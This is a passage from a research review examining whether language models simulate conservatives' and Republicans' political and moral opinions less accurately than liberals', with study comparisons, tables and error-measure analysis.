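Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, made the most detailed comparison. They gave statements from research on the theory to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek's chat model and Wizard-Vicuna-30B, an open model with few safety restrictions, to rate for agreement. The main results pool these four models, all of which are well behind today's best. The human answers came from the same 2,212 people whom Graham and colleagues studied, including 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives.

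The models answered under three conditions, the first with no persona. In the second, the prompt asked for the perspective of someone with a liberal or conservative ideology, "while not centering or emphasizing this theme". The third added a short biography of an invented person. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues wrote 14 biographies for each side, using traits that Pew's surveys associate with liberals or conservatives, such as age, religion, education and views of the economy.

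The table gives the simulated average minus the human average for the second and third conditions. A positive number means the models gave a concern more weight than real people of that ideology did. Giving too much weight to harm or fairness is an error in the liberal direction, and giving too much to any of the other three is an error in the conservative direction. Five numbers here have the opposite sign from the published table, because the published signs contradict that table's other columns.

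| Concern | Liberal label | Conservative label | Liberal biography | Conservative biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | +0.22 | +0.80 | +0.29 | +0.56 |
| Fairness | +0.09 | +0.63 | −0.07 | +0.29 |
| Loyalty | +0.20 | +0.80 | −0.16 | +1.13 |
| Authority | −0.29 | +0.44 | −0.54 | +1.38 |
| Purity | +0.03 | +0.49 | −0.15 | +1.38 |
| Average size | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.95 |

With a label, the models' errors were almost four times as large for conservatives as for liberals. Simulated conservatives differed from real ones on all five concerns, while simulated liberals did not differ significantly from real ones on fairness or purity. Biographies increased the average error for both groups. For conservatives, the errors on harm and fairness fell, but the error nearly tripled on purity and more than tripled on authority.

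Some of that excess may reflect a real difference between the people described and the people surveyed. One of the conservative biographies describes a 61-year-old Protestant who owns a hardware store in a small town in Iowa. The real conservatives were visitors to a research website whose participants had a median age of 28, and they included a larger share of slight conservatives than the country does. A real shop owner like the one described might well value authority more than they do. However, the liberal biographies were also built from typical traits, and the models' answers based on them stayed fairly close to those of real liberals.

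The scoring is also uncertain, because the paper describes a scale from 1 to 6 but the prompt it prints uses 0 to 5. If the researchers had renumbered the models' answers but not the human ones, every error in the table would be one point too high, and the simulated liberals would actually be the less accurate group. The printed prompt makes such renumbering unlikely.

The second uncertainty is about the human averages. The paper describes giving the models only agreement statements, but the differences between liberals and conservatives implied by its figures match Graham and colleagues' data only if we average both parts of the questionnaire. If we use the human answers to agreement statements alone, the average error with a label is about 0.35 for liberals and 0.65 for conservatives, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.47 to 0.30.

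### Why the unprompted answers look conservative

The models' answers without a persona had no consistent political direction, so we can't explain their poor match with conservatives as a pull towards a default liberal morality. They gave every moral concern more weight than either human group did. They were closer to liberals on harm and fairness, and closer to conservatives on loyalty, authority and purity. On average, they were closer to conservatives (a distance of 0.70) than to liberals (0.88).

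These unprompted answers were also very similar to those given with a conservative label. Adding that label significantly changed only fairness, which fell by 0.34. A liberal label lowered purity by 1.67, authority by 1.59 and loyalty by 0.76.

The models' default answers may look conservative because the models tend to agree with statements, a possibility Smith-Vaniz and colleagues also raise. I think this is more likely than the models being conservative by default. The questionnaire's statements are worded in favour of the concerns they measure, so a model that agrees with nearly everything scores high on all five. This flat profile resembles the conservative pattern more than the liberal one, even if the model has no conservative opinions.

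Park and colleagues found such a mismatch in GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. They repeatedly asked it to state its political identity and then answer the moral questions. Its stated identity was conservative in 99.6 percent of runs, but liberal in 99.3 percent when they reversed the order of the answer options. Its moral scores looked right-leaning in both cases.

The conservative label and the conservative biographies therefore seem to fail for different reasons. The models' harm score was 0.73 above that of real conservatives without any prompting, and 0.80 above with the label. The label did not correct the existing error, so this is mostly a failure of steering. The biographies did change the answers, but moved them much too far on authority and purity, which Smith-Vaniz and colleagues interpret as a sign of stereotyping.

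The conservative prompt slightly reduced the average error, from 0.70 with no persona to 0.63. The paper's introduction describes this prompt as lowering the match with human conservatives, which is true only in comparison with how well the liberal prompt worked.

### Earlier models and other questionnaires

Simmons had already shown that political labels change a model's moral language in roughly the expected direction. The study tested one model from Meta and three from OpenAI, including versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Simmons gave each model a short scenario and asked it to explain, as a liberal or a conservative, why the scenario was moral or immoral. Simmons then used three published word lists to count the words associated with each concern.

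In 49 of the 60 combinations of model, word list and concern, the liberal label increased words about harm or fairness, or the conservative label increased words about loyalty, authority or purity. The 11 exceptions were all small. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) found the same pattern in newer models that judged moral dilemmas. But Simmons compared liberal text only with conservative text from the same model, not with explanations by real liberals and conservatives, so the result fits either an accurate portrait of conservatives or a gross exaggeration.

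Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) compared models with people in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*. They added up the errors on the five scores for DaVinci2, a version of GPT-3. The table shows the totals against the liberals and conservatives in an anonymous online sample.

| Prompt | Distance from real liberals | Distance from real conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 4.03 | 1.23 |
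| "You are politically liberal" | 2.53 | 2.64 |
| "You are politically conservative" | 6.03 | 2.44 |

The liberal prompt brought GPT-3 closer to liberals, but the conservative prompt doubled its distance from conservatives. The conservative persona gave less weight to fairness, which real conservatives rate highly. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a caricature of conservatism from its training text.

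This is good evidence of a caricature, but poor evidence that the model simulates conservatives less accurately than liberals. Simulated liberals were 2.53 from real liberals and simulated conservatives were 2.44 from real conservatives, so the two were about equally wrong. The conservative prompt looks worse only because the model's unprompted scores were already so close to those of real conservatives. They were probably close because both sets of scores were fairly flat. Against a sample of American students, the distances were 2.60 for liberals and 2.90 for conservatives, so the model was slightly less accurate for conservatives, as is usual.

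GPT-3 was also less generous when it played a conservative. In a simulated conversation with a charity worker, it gave an average of $96 as a liberal and $24 as a conservative, and as a conservative it usually gave nothing. Abdulhai and colleagues cite research on real Americans in which conservatives gave more than liberals, so the model got the direction of the difference wrong, not just its size.

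*Political Bias in LLMs* (Münker, 2024) tested 12 open models and found a clearer gap. Each model completed the questionnaire 50 times per persona, given only a political label. The average distance from the matching human group was 0.67 points for liberals and 0.97 for conservatives. Those averages include South Korean respondents. Recalculating from the published table gives 0.78 and 0.95 against American respondents alone, and 0.46 and 0.85 against the anonymous online sample. In the online sample, three of the 12 models, all older, matched conservatives better than liberals.

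Münker's table also suggests that models exaggerate conservative views when told to be conservative. In both the American and the anonymous samples, at least eight of the 12 models came closer to real conservatives when told to be moderate than when told to be conservative. The table gives the size of each gap but not its direction, so it doesn't show which moral concerns were responsible.

### What people get wrong about conservatives

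Graham and colleagues gave people much the same task as the models. Their 2,212 participants were American volunteers on the website Project Implicit, 53 percent of them liberal, 24 percent moderate and 23 percent conservative. Participants could answer each of the two parts as themselves, as a typical liberal or as a typical conservative, which made six possible questionnaires. Each person completed four, assigned at random. The researchers then compared the guesses with what liberals and conservatives had said about themselves.

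People knew which group cared more about each concern, but they exaggerated the differences. Averaged over the five concerns and both parts, they expected liberals and conservatives to differ by 1.34 points, while the real difference was 0.68. Even people at the two ends of the political scale differed by only about 1.00. The averages in the article's text are slightly different and make the exaggeration look larger.

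Liberals were the least accurate about both liberals and conservatives. Their largest error was underestimating how much conservatives care about harm and fairness, by about one standard deviation on average. Moderates underestimated this by 0.48 standard deviations, and conservatives themselves underestimated it by 0.34. All three groups also overestimated how much conservatives care about loyalty, authority and purity, liberals by 0.55 standard deviations, conservatives by 0.34 and moderates by 0.28.

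Stereotypes about liberals were less one-sided. Liberals thought the typical liberal cared more about harm and fairness than real liberals did, while moderates and conservatives slightly underestimated how much liberals cared about them. All three groups underestimated how much liberals cared about loyalty, authority and purity, liberals most of all.

As a result, people show something like a partisan accuracy gap. When everyone's guesses are pooled, the average error is 0.57 points for guesses about conservatives and 0.14 for guesses about liberals. This is partly because errors about conservatives mostly went in the same direction, while errors about liberals partly cancelled out. The sample also contained more than twice as many liberals as conservatives, and liberals made the largest errors.

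Graham and colleagues note that their participants were not representative of the country, and that conservatives who visit such a website may know more liberals than most conservatives do. Participants may also have taken "typical" to mean a loyal party supporter rather than an average one, so the researchers also compared the guesses with the answers of extreme partisans. Finally, they compared the guesses with answers from a nationally representative survey of 1,001 people, on the questions the two surveys shared, and again found exaggeration.

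### Do models share the human stereotype?

The models tend to agree with everything, so their raw errors are hard to compare with human ones. Subtracting the liberal average from the conservative average gives a fairer comparison, because it removes anything that raises both equally. It also avoids the uncertainty about how Smith-Vaniz and colleagues numbered the scale. The table shows this difference, and the figures for people use only the agreement statements.

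| Concern | Real difference | People's guess | Models with labels | Models with biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | −0.55 | −1.00 | +0.03 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.14 | −0.32 |
| Loyalty | +0.47 | +1.15 | +0.89 | +1.58 |
| Authority | +1.20 | +2.04 | +1.55 | +2.74 |
| Purity | +1.41 | +2.12 | +1.50 | +2.57 |

People exaggerate all five differences between liberals and conservatives, while the models exaggerate only some of them. With biographies, the models exaggerate the differences in loyalty, authority and purity even more than people do. With labels, they exaggerate the differences in loyalty and authority less than people do and get purity almost right. In both conditions, they understate the differences in harm and fairness. With labels, simulated conservatives care about harm as much as simulated liberals do.

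So these models don't reproduce the worst human error, which is to think that conservatives care little about suffering or unfairness. Their tendency to agree may hide some of this error, since a model that endorses nearly every statement about harm can't show much difference between its liberal and conservative personas. GPT-3 came closer to the full human stereotype. Its conservative persona put less weight on fairness and refused to give to charity, much as liberals in Graham and colleagues' study imagined conservatives would. If models learn about conservatives mainly from what outsiders write, we would expect the later models to underestimate these concerns too, but their simulated conservatives care more about harm and fairness than real conservatives do.

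## When does the gap shrink, vanish or reverse?

The partisan accuracy gap changes in size, and sometimes in direction, with the persona label, the model, the question, the measure of error and the country. This variation comes partly from the models and partly from how researchers choose questions and score answers. The part that comes from researchers' choices would remain even if a model represented both parties' views equally well.

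### Republicans and conservatives

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models on survey results, but they also tested four base models without that training, three Llama models from Meta and Mistral-7B. Each prompt named a group in the question-and-answer format. The error is the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the group's real ones, measured on about 500 questions from OpinionQA and 133 from the GSS. The table shows the Republican error minus the Democratic error and the conservative error minus the liberal error, so a positive number means the model was less accurate for the right.

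| Model | Party gap, OpinionQA | Ideology gap, OpinionQA | Party gap, GSS | Ideology gap, GSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | +0.024 | −0.023 | −0.014 | −0.040 |
| Llama-2-13B | +0.077 | −0.028 | +0.037 | −0.013 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.020 | −0.022 | +0.007 | −0.016 |
| Llama-3-70B | +0.056 | +0.015 | +0.059 | +0.026 |

In this paper, the direction of Llama-2-7B's accuracy gap on OpinionQA depends on whether respondents are labeled by party or ideology. The model's error was higher for Republicans (0.196) than for Democrats (0.172), but on the same questions it was lower for conservatives (0.169) than for liberals (0.192).

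Republicans and conservatives are largely the same people, yet Llama-2-13B had an error of 0.235 with the Republican label and 0.153 with the conservative one. That difference is larger than any partisan gap in the table. A poor understanding of the American right should affect both labels, so it can't explain the difference. The model may instead be reacting to the form of the prompt. In this format the persona is a lettered answer to a multiple-choice question, and a small model might repeat that letter in its next answer.

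Suh and colleagues also tested whether Llama-2-7B uses the labels at all. If it does, its answers under a group's label should match that group's real answers better than its answers under another group's label do. They found no such pattern and concluded that labels cannot steer this model. Its average error across 22 groups was 0.173, barely better than the 0.178 they got by spreading answers evenly over all the options.

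A model that spreads its answers almost evenly across the response options will do worst on groups whose members mostly agree with one another. Llama-2-7B's errors fit this pattern. Among the party and ideology groups, they were lowest for moderates (0.151) and independents (0.155) and highest for people who were very conservative (0.208) or very liberal (0.202).

The three smaller models are therefore poor evidence about whether there is a gap. Llama-3-70B, the most accurate of the four, was less accurate for Republicans and for conservatives on both sets of questions. That result supports a gap, though the gap between parties was two to four times as large as the gap between ideologies.

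In a 2024 study, Moon and colleagues gave models long life stories as personas. Suh and colleagues cite the study for the finding that base models predict survey answers better than tuned ones. That finding is not about either party.

### The measure of error

Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared a much larger set of models with 17,673 Americans who had answered 30 policy questions in the 2021 Cooperative Election Study. The paper is an unfinished draft with several empty sections, but its tables are detailed. For each policy, the researchers calculated the difference between the shares of real and simulated party members who supported it, then took the median across the 30 policies.

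The median error was larger for Republicans than for Democrats in all 31 models listed. For example, GPT-5 mini had a median error of 0.190 for Republicans and 0.109 for Democrats, and Gemini 3 Flash had 0.333 and 0.200. The gap on American policy questions is therefore common across developers and model sizes.

In the same project, the gap reversed in most models when Shor and colleagues used another measure. They estimated each respondent's ideal point, a position on a single scale from liberal to conservative, from the answers to all the questions. They then compared each simulated respondent's position with the real respondent's. The average squared error was larger for Democrats in 18 of 27 models.

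The two results are compatible. Suppose a model overstates Democratic support for every liberal policy by ten points. Each error is small, but they all go in the same direction, so together they move the simulated Democrats well to the left. Larger errors about Republicans can partly cancel out if some are too liberal and others too conservative. The draft doesn't show whether this happened, but nearly every model in it placed the two parties further apart than they really are.

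GPT-3.5's partisan gap is smaller when measured by mean error than by median error. Its median error was 0.290 for Republicans and 0.106 for Democrats, a ratio of 2.7. Its mean errors were 0.295 and 0.176, a ratio of 1.7. The ratio of the means is lower because the model was badly wrong about Democrats on a few policies. The mean error for the whole sample was only 0.103, so the errors about different parties partly cancelled out, and a pollster who checked only the national figures would have missed most of the problem.

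The order of the facts in the prompt also affects the answers. Shor and colleagues shuffled the same facts about 200 respondents 100 times, and GPT-3.5's estimate of support for a policy varied by 6 to 20 percentage points, depending on the policy. They don't report this by party, but variation of that size could noticeably change a gap measured with only one ordering.

### Opinions about opponents

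In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) studied how simulated respondents' opinions change, whereas most studies measure what those opinions are. Their human data came from America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 registered voters answered questions before and after reading balanced briefings and discussing them. The researchers gave GPT-5.1 a persona for each voter, with party and 12 other traits, and asked it the same questions with and without the briefings.

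Five of the questions gave a claim about "those people", meaning the other side, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 10. Four of the claims were hostile, such as that those people don't know enough, and one was the charitable claim that they have good reasons for their views. In the published averages, growing agreement with the charitable claim counts as growing hostility. The table reverses that item, so a positive number always means more hostility.

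| Party | Change in real people | Change in GPT-5.1 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | −0.52 | +0.39 | 0.91 |
| Republicans | −0.76 | +0.63 | 1.39 |
| Independents | −0.63 | +0.60 | 1.23 |

Real people in all three groups became less hostile, while the simulated people in all three became more hostile. Wali and Tayyab call this pattern symmetric and argue that it rules out a bias against one party as the cause. The error is in the same direction for every group, but it is about 50 percent larger for Republicans than for Democrats. Roughly half of that difference arises because hostility fell more among real Republicans than among real Democrats.

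GPT-5.1 did much better on policy, moving in the opposite direction from real people on 12 of 47 questions, compared with four of the five about opponents. Wali and Tayyab give results by party only for the questions about opponents, so we can't tell from the study whether there was a partisan gap on policy. Some of the error may have arisen because the real voters talked to one another, while the personas only read the briefings.

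### Reactions to news headlines

In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) found a partisan gap on some judgements but not others in the same experiment. They took ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal news outlet, and had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite them in calmer language closer to a conservative style. Then 176 conservatives and 172 liberals rated a mixture of original and rewritten headlines. The researchers also had o3-mini simulate the participants, using their demographic details and scores on several attitude scales.

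The table shows how much the rewriting changed the average rating. The bias scale runs from 0 to 6, and the others run from 1 to 7.

| Judgement | Real conservatives | Simulated conservatives | Real liberals | Simulated liberals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased against own side | −0.38 | −0.96 | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| Trustworthy | +0.41 | +0.50 | +0.14 | +0.13 |
| Tells the whole story | +0.19 | +0.48 | +0.03 | +0.20 |
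| Open to the perspective | +0.32 | +0.53 | +0.10 | −0.03 |

The model overstated the effect on conservatives for all four judgements. Its error differed significantly between conservatives and liberals for bias and openness, but not for trustworthiness or completeness. For openness, the model overstated the effect on conservatives by 0.21 and understated the effect on liberals by 0.13. These errors were not very different in size, but the difference between them was significant because they were in opposite directions.

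The large gap on perceived bias partly reflects the study's design. Simulated liberals saw almost no bias against liberals in the original headlines, so rewriting the headlines could hardly lower the score. Feroz and Kunst had also deliberately chosen headlines that conservatives distrusted, so the reaction to predict was much larger among conservatives. On this judgement, a model that doubled every real effect would have an error of 0.38 for conservatives and 0.05 for liberals, even though it treated both groups the same way.

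When the researchers repeated the simulation with five other models, three of them (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o3) wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly to the rewritten headlines.

### Black Republicans

In American surveys, party and race usually predict the same opinions, so people whose party and race predict different opinions are a useful test. Shor and colleagues conclude that models simulate these rare groups, such as Black Republicans, much less accurately. The detailed figures cover only GPT-3.5 and are less clear than this conclusion suggests.

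The average error was 0.269 for the 121 Black Republicans in the survey and 0.295 for all Republicans, so by this measure the simulation was slightly more accurate for the rarer group. The draft also has a column labelled "majority", which seems to give the share of policies on which the real and simulated majorities took the same side. By that measure, the simulation was far less accurate for Black Republicans, at 50 percent compared with 80 percent for all Republicans.

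Both can be true if Black Republicans are closely divided on many policies. If 52 percent of them support a policy and the model predicts 40 percent, the error is only 12 points, but the model puts the majority on the wrong side. If 90 percent support it and the model predicts 60 percent, the error is 30 points, but the model puts the majority on the right side.

With 121 people, the margin of error on an evenly divided question is also about nine points either way, so the survey can't always establish which side has the real majority. This makes the "majority" figure weaker evidence than it looks. There is still reason to expect models to simulate this group inaccurately. Shor and colleagues found that models rely heavily on party and use other traits much less accurately, so a model may answer for a Black Republican much as it would for any other Republican.

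Among Democrats, the error was larger for Black respondents (0.208) than for white ones (0.165), so a model can do worse even when the combination of race and party is not unusual.

### Outside the United States

If models had a general difficulty simulating the political right, we would expect to see it in other countries too. *Representation Bias in Political Sample Simulations with Large Language Models* (Qi, Lyu and Luo, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to predict votes in the United States and Germany. With American personas that included ideology and party, the predictions showed the usual gap, matching the reported votes of 95.8 percent of Democrats and 89.9 percent of Republicans.

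In Germany, GPT-3.5 predicted the votes of supporters of the AfD, a right-wing populist party, better than those of supporters of two left-wing parties, the Greens and the Left. There was no consistent left-right pattern, however. Agreement was above 80 percent for supporters of the AfD, the centre-right CDU/CSU and the centre-left SPD, and much lower for supporters of the Greens, the Left and the FDP, which favours free markets.

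Qi and colleagues suggest that how accurately a model simulates voters depends on how well ideology and party predict their votes. Americans mostly vote for their own party. Germans have more parties to choose from and may vote with a coalition in mind, so someone who leans towards the Greens might have good reasons to vote for the SPD. This explanation fits the German results better than a bias against the right does, although the researchers did not test it directly.

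In *Human Preferences in Large Language Model Latent Space*, Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2025) studied the internal calculations of 14 models, seven base and seven tuned, instead of their answers. They trained a classifier to recognise each German party from a model's internal state as it processed the party's policy statements. They then used the classifier to find the model components most closely associated with each party, and measured how strongly different personas activated those components.

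Four of the seven base models leaned towards the AfD, while the tuned models leaned more towards the CDU and parties to its left. So the political direction of the error varies between models, and some make the simulated electorate too right-wing. But these results describe the whole electorate and don't show how accurately a model simulates each party's voters. For example, a model that assigned everyone to the AfD would be right about every AfD voter and wrong about everyone else.

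Ball and colleagues also cite a study of the 2024 European Parliament elections by von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz as evidence that accuracy differs between countries and languages. Researchers who compared a right-wing party in one country with a left-wing party in another could easily mistake these differences for differences between parties.

### Are Republicans harder to predict?

If Qi and colleagues are right that Republicans with the same traits disagree with one another more than Democrats with the same traits do, any method that relies on those traits will make more errors about Republicans when its predictions are compared with individual answers.

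A fair test would compare the language model with a statistical model that uses the same traits, as Huang and Lee did, and would make that comparison separately for each party. In this invented example, both models predict yes-or-no answers to two questions, and the numbers are the percentages of people whose answers each model gets wrong.

| Question | Party | Language model | Statistical model | Excess error |
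|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Democrats | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| A | Republicans | 42 | 40 | 2 |
| B | Democrats | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| B | Republicans | 42 | 15 | 27 |

The language model has a partisan gap of 30 points on both questions. On question A, Republicans with identical traits split 60 to 40, so even the best guess is wrong for 40 percent of them. The language model does slightly worse than the best guess, by the same amount for both parties, so the gap in excess error is zero. On question B, traits do predict Republicans' answers. Perhaps older Republicans mostly say yes and younger ones mostly say no. The statistical model uses this pattern but the language model doesn't, so a 25-point gap in excess error remains.

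The comparison can also reveal a gap that doesn't appear in the raw scores. Suppose the language model mispredicts 20 percent of respondents in each party, while the statistical model mispredicts 18 percent of Democrats and 5 percent of Republicans. The raw gap is zero, but the language model's error exceeds the statistical model's by 2 points for Democrats and 15 points for Republicans, a gap of 13 points.

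Researchers would need to fit the statistical model separately for each party, because age or religion may predict opinions in one party but not the other.

Shor and colleagues come close to this test with a measure called proportionate reduction in error. If always guessing the majority answer makes E₁ errors and the language model makes E₂, the measure is

PRE = (E₁ − E₂) / E₁.

The best model in the paper, from Anthropic, scored 0.346, meaning it made about a third fewer errors than guessing the majority answer would. However, the paper doesn't report this measure by party, and the majority answer is easier to beat than a statistical model that uses every trait in the persona.

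PRE can also mislead because it is a ratio. On question A, always guessing the majority answer within each party would give the wrong answer for 10 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans. The language model makes two more errors per hundred people than this in both parties, but its PRE would be −0.20 for Democrats and −0.05 for Republicans, making it look four times as bad for Democrats. Reporting the number of extra errors alongside PRE avoids this problem.

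In principle, predictability matters less when researchers compare distributions of answers, because a model can match a 60 to 40 split exactly by having 60 of every 100 simulated Republicans say yes. But tuned models often give the same answer every time they simulate the same persona. If a model always chooses the most likely answer, it turns a 60 to 40 split into 100 to 0, an error of 40 points. Doing the same to a 90 to 10 split produces an error of only 10 points, so the model will look less accurate for the more divided party.

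If a model spreads its answers almost evenly, as Llama-2-7B does, its simulation of the more united party will instead look less accurate. The gap between the same two parties can therefore go in either direction, depending on whether a model's answers are too concentrated or too spread out.

### Small groups and contentious questions

The human figures also contain sampling error, which is larger for smaller groups. Suh and colleagues estimated this error by repeatedly drawing new samples from the real respondents and measuring how far each sample was from the original. On OpinionQA, the average distance was 0.016 for Democrats and 0.019 for Republicans, but 0.079 for Hindus and 0.089 for Muslims. Sampling error therefore can't explain a gap of 0.056 between the two main parties, though it could explain a gap of that size between two small religious groups.

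The choice of questions may have a larger effect. The 500 OpinionQA questions are a selection from the full collection, chosen because demographic groups disagreed about them. This matters most for a model that ignores its persona. Call its fixed set of answers M, and the real answers of Democrats and Republicans D and R. Wasserstein distance works like distance on a map, where going from M to R by way of D can't be shorter than going directly. So

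W(M, R) ≤ W(M, D) + W(D, R),

and the same holds with the parties swapped. The gap between the two errors can therefore never exceed W(D, R), the real distance between the parties. If the parties agree on a question, such a model can't have a partisan gap on it. Selecting questions on which groups disagree raises the limit.

Suh and colleagues chose their GSS questions without selecting for disagreement. The party gap was smaller on these questions than in the other survey for three of the four models, and practically unchanged for Llama-3-70B. This fits the idea that contentious questions enlarge the gap for models that make little use of the persona. But the surveys also differ in topics, dates and methods, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of disagreement.

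### Old surveys and newer models

An outdated survey, such as the older ANES answers that Jeoung and colleagues used, can make an accurate model look wrong. Suppose Republicans averaged 3.5 on a five-point question in 2019 and 4.1 in 2025. If researchers compare a model that correctly describes Republicans in 2025 with the 2019 survey, it will seem to make them 0.6 points too extreme. If Democrats' answers did not change, the result will look like a partisan accuracy gap.

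Wali and Tayyab compared models from 2024 and 2025 with opinions from 2019, and they recommend repeating the study with newer human data. Their main measure is less affected by this time gap than most, because it compares answers before and after a briefing, although people's reactions to a briefing may change as well. Shor and colleagues chose 2021 because they were reasonably sure that all their models' training data extended that far. The models could therefore have learned about the period, but they may not answer as people would have then.

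Researchers could test for this by scoring the same simulated answers against surveys from several years. If the error for Republicans shrinks as the surveys get newer, the model's answers probably reflect views Republicans held later. Researchers could also state the survey year in the persona prompt and check whether the answers move towards that year's results, which would show whether the model can correct for the error.

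## Does a left-leaning default opinion cause the gap?

Researchers' choices of questions and measures account for part of the partisan gap, but Shor and colleagues found a gap in so many models that the models probably contribute too. The most familiar explanation is the model's default opinion. If that opinion is left of centre and a persona prompt only partly replaces it, some of it will remain in every simulated answer and make the answers less accurate for simulated Republicans than for simulated Democrats.

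### A default that dilutes the persona

We can write this explanation as a mixture. A share 1 − w of the simulated answers follows the real group's distribution, and a share w follows the model's default. As before, H(k) and S(k) are the shares of real and simulated respondents who chose category k or lower. Let M(k) be the same share for the default. Then

S(k) = (1 − w)H(k) + wM(k).

Subtracting H(k) from both sides gives

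S(k) − H(k) = w[M(k) − H(k)].

The Wasserstein distance adds up the sizes of these differences across the answer scale, so

W(S, H) = w × W(M, H).

The error for a group is therefore w times the distance between the default and that group. The signed error is w times the difference found by subtracting the group's average from the default's average.

Suppose the model's default opinion is 0.4 from Democrats' opinion and 1.2 from Republicans', and w, the share of that distance that remains after the persona prompt, is 0.3. The errors are then 0.12 and 0.36, a gap of 0.24. The persona prompt works equally well for both parties, removing 70 percent of the distance in each case. The error is larger for Republicans only because the default is further from their opinion.

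The direction of the error depends on where the default is. If real Democrats average 2.0 on a five-point scale, real Republicans average 3.6, and the default is 2.4, the simulated averages are 2.12 and 3.24, so both parties are too moderate. If the default is instead 1.6, to the left of both parties, simulated Democrats average 1.88, which is slightly too liberal, and simulated Republicans average 3.00, which is much too moderate. A default could make simulated Republicans too conservative only if it were to the right of real Republicans.

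The mixture pulls both parties towards the same point, so the distance between them is multiplied by 1 − w. In the first example, it shrinks from 1.6 to 1.12. A single value of w should also fit both parties. In the example from the first section, real Republicans averaged 4.0, the default was 2.5 and simulated Republicans averaged 3.2, which implies a w of 0.53. Simulated Democrats should then average 2.27, compared with 2.0 for real Democrats. If they averaged 1.6, something other than the default would have to be affecting the simulated answers.

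That something could be exaggeration. Suppose the persona prompt first moves the two parties' answers apart, each by the same amount, and the default opinion then makes up 30 percent of each simulated answer. In the table, Democrats are still at 2.0, the default at 2.4 and Republicans at 3.6. The last column is the size of the Republican error minus the size of the Democratic error.

| Outward push | Signed error, Democrats | Signed error, Republicans | Gap |
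|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.12 | −0.36 | +0.24 |
| 0.2 | −0.02 | −0.22 | +0.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.23 | −0.01 | −0.22 |
| 0.8 | −0.44 | +0.20 | −0.24 |

When exaggeration is small, simulated Republicans are too moderate and less accurate than simulated Democrats. When it is larger, the pull to the left cancels part of the Republican exaggeration, and the Democrats become less accurate. Republicans are not both too conservative and less accurate than Democrats in any row, so a left-leaning default can't produce that combination when both parties are exaggerated equally.

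Several results from earlier sections resemble the lower rows. GPT-4 exaggerated both parties' positions, Democrats' more than Republicans', and the models that Bang and colleagues tested also put the parties too far apart. Mixing in a default opinion can only bring the parties closer together, so w would have to be negative to fit those results. A default might still influence these models' answers, but it can't be the main source of their errors.

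### How far left are the defaults?

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) placed 41 language models and 60,000 survey respondents on one scale from liberal to conservative, based on their answers to 46 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study. Strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2. Every model scored below zero, on the Democratic side.

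The study has since added newer models, which also lean left. Claude 4.6 Sonnet was one of the most conservative models on this scale, yet it was only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat. GPT-4o was well to the left of the average strong Democrat. If a model's default were exactly at −3, even a small weight on it (w = 0.1) would move simulated strong Republicans 0.72 points to the left and leave the average of simulated strong Democrats unchanged.

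The prompt told the models to pretend to be an American voter, so their answers were not entirely free of a persona. Aldahoul and colleagues therefore repeated the questions without that instruction, and the lean remained. Among the 33 models that took a position often enough to compare, agreement with the original answers averaged about 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, which would mean about 85 percent of answers were identical if support and opposition were equally common.

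A model's political position relative to other models also depends on the task. When Aldahoul and colleagues asked the models to vote on bills as members of Congress, GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative, but on the voter survey it was among the most liberal. A researcher who wanted to include a model's default opinion in the mixture would therefore have to measure it using the same questions as the simulation, with nearly the same wording.

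Models' default opinions also vary by issue. On healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare, most models were to the left of strong Democrats. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most were between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. If simulated answers mix the model's default opinion with the group's own, simulated strong Democrats should be too liberal on climate and too moderate on immigration, while simulated Republicans should be too moderate on both.

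If a left-leaning default causes the gap, the gap should reverse on the few issues where the default leans conservative. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) had people rate AI models' answers and found that the default answers leaned liberal overall. But on school vouchers, and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, conservatives approved of most models' default answers more than liberals did. If simulated Republicans were as inaccurate relative to simulated Democrats on school vouchers as on climate, the default would be a poor explanation for the gap. Comparing issues would test this explanation better than averaging over a whole survey, because the default's lean varies by issue.

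Other measures show a similar lean overall. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in role-play scenarios lasting several turns. The models averaged 16.4 out of 20 on liberal traits such as egalitarianism, but 9.34 on conservative traits such as deference to authority. The moral questionnaire described in an earlier section is an exception, since the models' answers to it without a persona had no consistent political direction.

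### What a persona prompt leaves behind

A model's default political lean affects simulation only if it persists when the model is given a persona. Santurkar and colleagues tested this with nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. Without a persona, text-davinci-003, the newest OpenAI model in the study, scored 0.721 for liberals and 0.683 for conservatives, where 1 is a perfect match. Four of the nine models, however, matched conservatives slightly better than liberals.

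They then took 500 contentious questions and 22 groups, including Democrats and Republicans, and measured how much a persona prompt improved the match between a model's answers and each group's. Most models came modestly closer to every group, but a model that matched one group better than another by default still did so when playing each of them.

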